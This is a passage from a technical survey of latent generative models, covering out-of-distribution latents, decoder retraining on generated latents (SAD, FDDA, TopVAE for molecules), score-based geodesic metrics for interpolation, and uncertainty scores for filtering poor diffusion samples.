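Clipping each latent coordinate to the range seen in ordinary samples is a simpler safeguard, but Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) explain in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* why it is not enough. They study tools that generate images on which a vision system fails. One tool, GIFTbench, repeatedly adds a little noise to a diffusion model's latents, keeps the changes that bring the vision system closer to failure and clips the result.

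The added noise accumulates, so after k steps with noise variances δ₁ to δₖ, each coordinate has a variance of 1 + δ₁ + … + δₖ before clipping. Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually has 16,384 latent coordinates, so the norm is normally close to 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the variance grows by 3%, the norm rises to 129.9, nearly three standard deviations above normal. Clipping barely reduces the norm, because the largest of 16,384 ordinary coordinates is already around 4 and very few exceed that range.

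Weissl and colleagues count a latent as out of distribution if its squared norm is above the 99th percentile for Gaussian noise. They calculate that, with one of GIFTbench's published settings, a latent was more likely than not to be out of distribution by the end of an average search. Clipping also changes the shape of the distribution. A normality test rejected most configurations within the first 5% of iterations.

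The search has no penalty for a broken image, so it can succeed by producing one. Human raters judged that 46% of GIFTbench's images still showed the intended object, compared with 79% for Weissl and colleagues' own method, which leaves the latent unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the denoising steps. The raters saw GIFTbench images from only two classes, and the methods differ in many ways, so clipping may not account for the whole gap.

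*StressDream* (2026), which optimizes the starting noise of video models, replaces clipping with a penalty. One part penalizes

$$\big(\|\varepsilon\|-\sqrt D\big)^2,$$

where ε is the noise and D its number of coordinates. The norm alone is a weak check, since a latent with every coordinate equal to one has exactly the right norm but looks nothing like noise. *StressDream* therefore also penalizes dependence between parts of the noise and unusual patterns in its frequencies.

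### Doubt about the decoder and doubt about the objective

A search can fail because either the decoder or the predicted score is unreliable at a code. Kalinin points out that the reliability of each depends on different data. The decoder learns from every training example, but the surrogate, the model that predicts scores, learns only from examples with a measured score. In Notin and colleagues' molecule searches, the VAE trained on 250,000 molecules, while the surrogate, a Gaussian process, started with 500. A code can therefore decode to a valid molecule whose predicted score is badly wrong.

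Conversely, the surrogate can become confident in a region where the decoder had no training data, as the search adds measurements there. It may then accurately predict a high score for a white blob. Notin and colleagues suggest limiting both mutual information, which measures only the decoder's uncertainty, and the Gaussian process's variance, which measures only the surrogate's.

Domain walls can also make the score harder to predict, because it changes abruptly at a wall between two classes with very different scores. A Gaussian process that assumes the same smoothness everywhere will either blur the jump or fit a short length scale everywhere, which makes each measurement less informative about its surroundings. Kalinin notes that this needn't happen when the two classes have similar scores. He also cautions that finding some proposals inside a wall doesn't prove that the search favors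 walls. To show that, points inside walls would have to make up a larger share of the proposals than of the candidates the search chose from.

Censoring can hinder discovery, since a rule that excludes ambiguous codes can remove the rare intermediate states mentioned earlier. Kalinin recommends checking what a limit would discard before applying it, and suggests that a graded penalty or deliberate exploration of the walls may work better. Notin and colleagues got poor results from a penalty, but they were maximizing a score rather than looking for rare states. Their uncertainty measure may also be low inside a wall, because different decoders can produce the same blend.

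## Diffusion models: mismatched latents and paths along the data

A latent diffusion model learns a distribution over latent codes, which avoids the holes of a Gaussian prior only to the extent that it matches the encoded data. The decoder trains on latents from the encoder, but at generation time it receives latents from the diffusion model. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) calls this the decoder train-generation mismatch.

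In *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch for the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. They paired it with iMF, a family of generators that can produce a latent, here 4,096 numbers, in one step. The Fréchet distance between generated and encoded latents, calculated like FID but without decoding, was 103.6 for the smallest generator and 91.6 for the largest, which also made better images. The difference grew inside the decoder. After its first upsampling block, a linear projection separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.999. That alone doesn't show that the images are bad, since a faint but consistent color cast would be enough to tell them apart.

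How much the mismatch can harm the images depends on how steep the decoder is. If both sets of latents are Gaussian, then

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{gen}}}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{rec}}}+L\sqrt{\mathrm{FD}_{\text{latent}}},$$

where the first two terms score generated and reconstructed images, and L bounds how fast the image features used by FID can change as the latent moves. The inequality says that generated images can be no farther from real ones than reconstructions are, plus whatever the decoder makes of the gap between the latents. It is only an upper bound, so closing the gap need not improve the images. It does expose a conflict, because a decoder needs to be steep to keep separate classes apart, and steepness also magnifies errors in the latents.

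To see where the trouble starts, Fang and colleagues added noise to an encoded image's latent, let the generator remove it and decoded the result. This process ranges from reconstruction, with no noise, to generation, with pure noise. They compared 13 autoencoders, training the same kind of generator on each. Autoencoders with better reconstruction FID did not tend to have better generation FID (rank correlation −0.34), but FID measured with 80% noise ranked them in almost the same order as generation FID (0.99). The high correlation is unsurprising because 80% noise is close to full generation. The low correlation matters more, since people often choose autoencoders by how well they reconstruct.

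### When a small error breaks a molecule

A small error in a latent usually causes only a small error in a decoded image, but it can make a decoded molecule impossible by misplacing a single bond. *Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses *dark areas* to mean latents that a diffusion model can reach but that decode to disconnected or chemically invalid molecules. To find them, the paper encodes 2,000 small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset, adds Gaussian noise at scales from zero to half the standard deviation of the encoded latents, and decodes the results. A decoded molecule counts as valid if it is connected and passes the checks of RDKit, a standard chemistry program.

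Across all noise levels, 90.5% of the results were valid for the paper's own autoencoder, TopVAE, compared with 44.4% for UAE and 32.6% for ADiT, two earlier autoencoders. A stricter test at the highest noise level also required every atom to have its normal number of bonds. TopVAE passed 66.2% of the time, UAE 2.3%, and ADiT never. Without noise, all three passed at least 95% of the time, so testing reconstruction alone would not have revealed the difference.

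TopVAE changes both the decoder and its training. The decoder first predicts which pairs of atoms are bonded, then chooses atom types, bond types and positions. If the predicted bonds leave the molecule in pieces, a step called TopoBridge adds the most likely bond between two pieces and repeats until all the pieces are connected.

The second change, ChemCO, works during training. It adjusts the predicted bond types to respect chemical rules, such as the maximum number of bonds each atom can form. The decoder then learns to imitate the adjusted bonds, but only for molecules where the adjustment brought them closer to the correct ones. Once trained, the decoder does not need ChemCO during generation. On larger, drug-like molecules, the share of stable, connected molecules was 93.3% with no ChemCO steps at generation time and 92.8% with 100. Training without ChemCO, however, cut the pass rate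 at the highest noise level on QM9 from 66% to 2%.

The perturbation test probably exaggerates how often generation goes wrong. On QM9, a diffusion model built on UAE produces valid, connected molecules 98.3% of the time, against 100% with TopVAE, so its sampler must mostly avoid the dark areas. Independent noise of half a standard deviation also makes a latent about 12% too long in high dimensions, and there is no particular reason to expect this from a trained generator. TopVAE's clearer gain on QM9 is that the generated 3D structures match the data more closely. A molecular version of FID improved from 0.88 to 0.21 for the structures, though it worsened from 0.13 to 0.19 for the bond graphs alone.

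On the drug-like molecules, the share of valid, connected results rose from 87.9% to 95.1%. But at the highest noise level TopVAE passed the strict test only 3.3% of the time, so most of the dark area around these molecules remains. UAE scored zero on the same test even without noise. That zero looks unreliable as a baseline, because about 90% of UAE's molecules met the same standard in another of the paper's tests, which added five atoms to a given fragment.

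### Tuning the decoder on generated latents

Another option is to keep the autoencoder's design and retrain its decoder on the latents it will receive from the generator. A generated latent has no correct image to serve as a target, so Fang and colleagues use their partly noised latents. At noise levels of 25–45%, a latent has passed through the generator but still corresponds to its source image, so the decoder can train to reproduce that image. The encoder and generator stay fixed.

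Without guidance, ten epochs of this training lowered FID from 16.6 to 12.2 for the smallest iMF model and from 9.8 to 7.5 for the largest. With guidance, FID was already much lower, and one epoch on guided latents reduced it from 3.37 to 2.81 for the smallest model and from 1.73 to 1.50 for the largest. The new decoder doesn't slow generation, but it reconstructs ordinary encoded images less faithfully.

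Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models*, doubt that partly noised latents contain the right errors. They decoded generated latents, encoded the resulting images again and measured how far the latents had moved. Generated latents moved no more than encoded ones, and the distance moved did not distinguish the two (AUROC 0.49), but a small network given the latents themselves did (0.96). Lei and colleagues conclude that generated latents lie on the same manifold as encoded ones but in different proportions. The round trip is a weak test of that, though, because the encoder could recover a latent accurately even if it decodes to a malformed animal.

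Their method, SAD, needs no paired images. It decodes a stored set of generated latents and compares the results, as a group, with 5,000 real photographs. The comparison uses features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and a discriminator trained on those features. Left alone, this would let the decoder drift, so a second term keeps it close to the original decoder D₀ on encoded images:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{x}\,\|D(E(x))-D_0(E(x))\|_1+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}.$$

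E is the encoder and D is the new decoder. Training takes about one GPU-hour, plus the time to generate the stored latents. FID improved for all four generators tested, from 2.30 to 2.13 for the weakest and from 1.15 to 0.98 for the strongest.

Lei and colleagues also compared several ways of adapting the decoder of DiT, a standard latent diffusion model, using their own versions of the rival methods. Lower is better in every column. The last column measures distance from real images in the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. These scores use 10,000 images, so they aren't comparable with the scores above.

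| Decoder | Generation FID | Reconstruction FID | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.32 | 2.63 | 51.4 |
| Trained with noise on encoded latents | 13.40 | 2.67 | 51.6 |
| Trained on perturbed latents with their source images | 13.10 | 2.59 | 50.8 |
| FDDA | 12.21 | 5.91 | 52.1 |
| SAD | 12.36 | 2.56 | 42.4 |

FDDA, the method of *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, also trains on fully generated latents. It scored best on FID, but its objective includes the features that FID uses. Its CLIP distance got slightly worse and its reconstruction much worse, so the FID gain partly reflects training on the metric's own features. SAD's gain in CLIP features, which it did not train on, is better evidence of improvement.

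Training with source images helped little here, but Fang and colleagues got large gains from it. Their generator can work in a single step and may make errors that are easier to correct. A reimplementation by competing researchers is also not always a fair test. A direct comparison on the same generators would resolve the difference.

*AudioGAR* (2026) finds the same mismatch in music models, where generated latents can be distinguished from encoded ones, and tunes the decoder on partly noised latents. *One-Step Token-to-Waveform Generation with MeanFlow in Latent Space* (2026) reduces artifacts in generated speech by training the decoder on the generator's output with losses computed on the waveform.

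### What a better decoder can hide

A decoder that makes every latent look realistic also removes signs that something went wrong. SAD mainly corrects color and texture. It reduced the saturation of DiT's images from 0.375 to 0.324, close to the real-photograph average of 0.323. Lei and colleagues say it can't repair wrong structure or restore missing variety. A dog with five legs would keep all five but get more natural fur, so the picture would be more convincing but still wrong.

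Their analysis of the method points to a further risk. Let q(z) and p(z) be the densities of the generator's and the encoder's latents at z. For small changes, the best correction at z is proportional to q(z)/p(z), because alignment is weighted by q(z) and the anchor by p(z). Where the generator produces latents three times as often as the encoder, the decoder changes three times as much as it would where the two densities are equal. In a hole, where p(z) is close to zero, the anchor hardly restrains the decoder, so the decoder is freest to produce plausible but made-up output where a warning would be most useful.

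Keeping the original decoder and comparing its output with SAD's could recover some of the warning. Lei and colleagues found that SAD changed generated images about nine times as much as reconstructed ones, and that the change tended to be larger for latents the generator overproduces. Nobody seems to have tried using this comparison as a detector. A filter based on DINOv2 features would be a poor substitute, since SAD is trained to produce images that look normal in those features.

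In text-to-image generation, SAD lowered FID from 34.7 to 23.6, but PickScore, a model of human preferences, favored the new image only 48% of the time. A gentler version reached 28.4 and won 67% of the time. Strong alignment also blurred some faces and put false texture on smooth surfaces. (PickScore has its own oddities. It preferred real photographs to the original decoder's images only 18% of the time.)

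TopVAE raises the same concern for molecules. Because TopoBridge connects whatever the decoder produces, a connected molecule no longer indicates a good latent. In one test, the diffusion model had to keep a given ring system and build 60 more atoms around it. With TopVAE, 51.4% of the results were stable and connected, compared with 5.6% with UAE, but the requested ring system survived in only 28.9%. A validity check alone would have passed many molecules that lacked it. TopVAE's rules also cover only bonds, and its generated drug-like structures were more strained than those in the dataset. Relaxing them released a median of 19.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 13.9 for the dataset molecules.

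### Measuring distance through the score

Interpolation is a separate problem for diffusion models because their starting noise has as many dimensions as the output, which leaves no low-dimensional latent space in which to look for a geodesic. Latent diffusion has an autoencoder, but it is built to compress images, and straight lines through its latents don't give coherent transitions.

Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, apply the idea of the pull-back metric to the score function instead of a decoder. The score s(x) is the gradient of the log density of noisy data. It points toward more probable images, and a diffusion model learns it as part of learning to denoise. With J as the Jacobian of the score, the metric is

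$$G(x)=J(x)^\top J(x),$$

so a step is long if it changes the score a lot.

Measuring a path's length by how much the score changes along it keeps the shortest paths near the data manifold. Suppose the data lie on a flat sheet, with standard deviation 1 along the sheet and no thickness, and the model adds noise with standard deviation 0.1. Moving one unit along the sheet changes the score by 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, while moving one unit away from it changes the score by 1/0.01, or 100. A step off the sheet therefore counts as about 100 times longer than the same step along it. The method needs no extra training because the model already provides the score.

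Finding a path doesn't require computing J either. Saito and Matsubara take two images, run the denoising process backward until they are 60% of the way to pure noise, and place nine points between them by spherical interpolation. They then adjust those points for 500 steps to minimize

$$E\approx\frac N2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\|s(x_{i+1})-s(x_i)\|^2,$$

where N is the number of intervals, and denoise each point to get an image.

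Earlier metrics for diffusion models used the density itself, making distances short where images are probable. Their paths bend toward the densest region, which tends to contain smooth, plain images, as with the flow models that assigned high density to house numbers. Interpolations therefore lose texture in the middle. Another metric uses only the direction of the score, so it penalizes leaving the manifold in only one direction, although thousands of directions lead off a thin manifold in image space.

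The most convincing test used video, because the output can be compared with a real frame. Each method received the first and third of three consecutive frames and had to produce the second. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Path | Natural scenes | People | Indoor and outdoor views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Spherical interpolation | 15.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
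| Density-based metric | 13.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Score-based pull-back | 8.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The new metric also gave the best perceptual scores on all three sets, though its lead over the density-based metric was smaller on these scores. For pairs of animal faces, which have no correct midpoint, its FID was 21.0, compared with 25.8 for the density-based metric and 26.1 for spherical interpolation.

Saito and Matsubara argue that their paths run parallel to the manifold and keep roughly the density of their endpoints. On C-shaped data in two dimensions, density varied least along their paths. But the paths can't keep their endpoints' density in general, because for a standard Gaussian the score is −x, so J is constant and the shortest path is a straight line. That line cuts inside the Gaussian shell, and the density along it is highest at the midpoint. Starting from spherical interpolation and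 taking a limited number of small steps may help keep the published paths from cutting inside the shell.

As with decoded paths, the discretized energy counts only the differences between neighboring points, so a path can jump between distant places with similar scores while adding little energy. When the two images in a pair showed different kinds of object, the new paths were less evenly spaced than spherical ones, which might be a sign of such jumps.

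The metric can also correct guidance, which sometimes pushes samples off the manifold. If guidance would change the score by Δ, the corrected change Δ̂ solves

$$(I+\lambda G)\,\hat\Delta=\Delta.$$

This leaves the part of Δ along the manifold nearly unchanged and shrinks the part across it. With strong guidance, one approximate solving step per denoising step lowered FID from 17.3 to 16.0, and images matched their prompts equally well. Generation took about three times as much computation, but a faster model trained to imitate the corrected one kept much of the benefit without the extra computation.

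### Learning the metric, or the path

Some uses need the metric as a matrix, for example to list the directions in which an image can change, and then the score's Jacobian is expensive. Bamberger, Gosztolai and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions*, train a network to predict the local geometry directly. They take a data point X, add noise of variance ε to get Y, and have the network predict

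$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}(X-Y)(X-Y)^\top$$

from Y alone. The best prediction is an average over every data point that could have produced Y. If Y lies on the manifold, those points are spread around it along the manifold, so the average is large in those directions and close to zero in the others. Bamberger and colleagues prove that it recovers the manifold's directions as the noise shrinks, even if the data fall into separate pieces.

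For a CIFAR-10 image, their network took 17 milliseconds and 9 megabytes of memory, while the score's Jacobian took 992 milliseconds and 27 gigabytes. On 64-pixel faces, the Jacobian didn't fit in memory. (Saito and Matsubara's interpolation avoids this computational load because it only compares scores.) Small steps in the learned directions also changed an image's features less than steps chosen using the Jacobian, which suggests that they stay closer to the data.

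To interpolate between two images, Bamberger and colleagues start at one and repeatedly move toward the other, keeping only the part of each move that lies along the manifold. Between handwritten digits of the same class, this produced smooth deformations, whereas straight-line interpolation superimposed the two digits. The path is not necessarily the shortest and may never reach the second image. That could be an advantage when the data lie in separate pieces, because a path that stops short reveals the gap between them.

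Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Score Manifold*, keep Saito and Matsubara's metric but avoid optimizing every path separately. They train a network φ to bend the straight line between any two points:

$$\gamma_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1+t(1-t)\,\varphi(x_0,x_1,t).$$

The factor t(1 − t) is zero at both ends, so the endpoints stay fixed. The paths fill in the time between recorded frames, and a second network learns to move along them, with an added pull that returns it to the path when it strays. Applications include video, physical simulations and the motion of molecules. If φ produces a path that crosses a gap in the data, the pull will hold the motion to that wrong route.

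*Trajectory Planning without Trajectory Data* (2026) uses a metric that takes less computation because it needs only the length of the score. It assumes that the score is near zero on the manifold and grows with distance from it, so the metric assigns a greater length to steps where the score is large. The assumption fails halfway between two equal clusters, where the score is zero, so the metric treats an empty point as part of the data, as the learned latent projection did. The Jacobian avoids this error because the score changes rapidly there.

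### Flagging poor samples

All of these metrics take the trained score as correct. To find samples for which the model itself is unreliable, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, ask how much an image would change if the model's weights were slightly different. An ensemble of decoders answers the same question for a VAE, but training several large diffusion models costs too much. They use a Laplace approximation, which can be added to a finished model. It replaces the posterior over weights with a Gaussian centered on the trained weights θ̂:

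$$q(\theta\,|\,\mathcal D)=\mathcal N(\hat\theta,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\big(\nabla^2_\theta\,\mathcal L(\hat\theta)\big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix of second derivatives measures how sharply the training loss ℒ rises as the weights change. The more tightly the data constrain a weight, the less variance it gets. To keep the computation manageable, Jazbec and colleagues vary only the last layer's weights and ignore correlations between them.

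For each image, they draw five sets of weights and generate again from the same noise. Comparing the results pixel by pixel works badly, because it mostly detects cluttered backgrounds. They therefore compute CLIP features for every version and measure how much these vary. If feature k has variance vₖ across the versions, the score is, up to a constant,

$$u=\frac12\sum_k\log(v_k+\sigma^2),$$

where σ is a small fixed number, such as 0.001. A high score means that small changes to the weights alter what the image appears to show.

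The test generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest scores. The results below are for UViT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

| Images kept | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| BayesDiff (uncertainty in pixels) | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Uncertainty in CLIP features | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

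The realism score measures how close an image is to real ones in the features of a pretrained network, without using uncertainty. Precision is measured in much the same way, which partly explains the score's high precision. Combining it with the uncertainty score gave the best FID, 7.60, which suggests that the two scores detect different faults.

The uncertainty score is a rough guide to the quality of a single image. Judging from the precision figures, about 45% of the 2,000 discarded images would have passed the precision test, compared with 61% of images in general. Some classes also have higher uncertainty throughout, so filtering removes more of their images and lowers recall. Still, the 25 most uncertain images were plainly bad, and it was hard to tell what most of them showed.

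Generating five extra versions adds 250 network evaluations to the usual 50. Generating one extra version with half the steps adds only 25, and on another model, ADM, this faster variant kept most of the gain. FID was 11.31 with random selection, 10.36 with the faster variant and 10.14 with the full method.

CLIP limits the method to natural images, but others have tried similar ideas on molecules. *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (2026) generated 10,000 molecules with each of two models and found rank correlations of −0.28 and −0.33 between its uncertainty score and stability. The correlations for likelihood were only −0.15 and −0.17, consistent with its poor results elsewhere. Even the stronger correlations are too weak to reliably predict the stability of any one molecule. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) estimates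 uncertainty with dropout because ensembles take too much compute and predicting an extra variance can interfere with denoising.

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to separate epistemic uncertainty from the randomness of sampling, so that varied outputs are not mistaken for uncertain ones. On a two-dimensional grid of clusters, its filter removed many of the samples that fell in the gaps between clusters. The largest gains came when the model had to extrapolate or choose between modes.

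In a latent diffusion model, the method of Jazbec and colleagues varies the denoiser's weights but keeps the decoder fixed. It can detect when small changes in the denoiser lead to different images, but not when the decoder is unreliable because a latent is far from its training data. If every version of the denoiser produces the same such latent, the decoder will return the same broken output each time, and the uncertainty score will be low.
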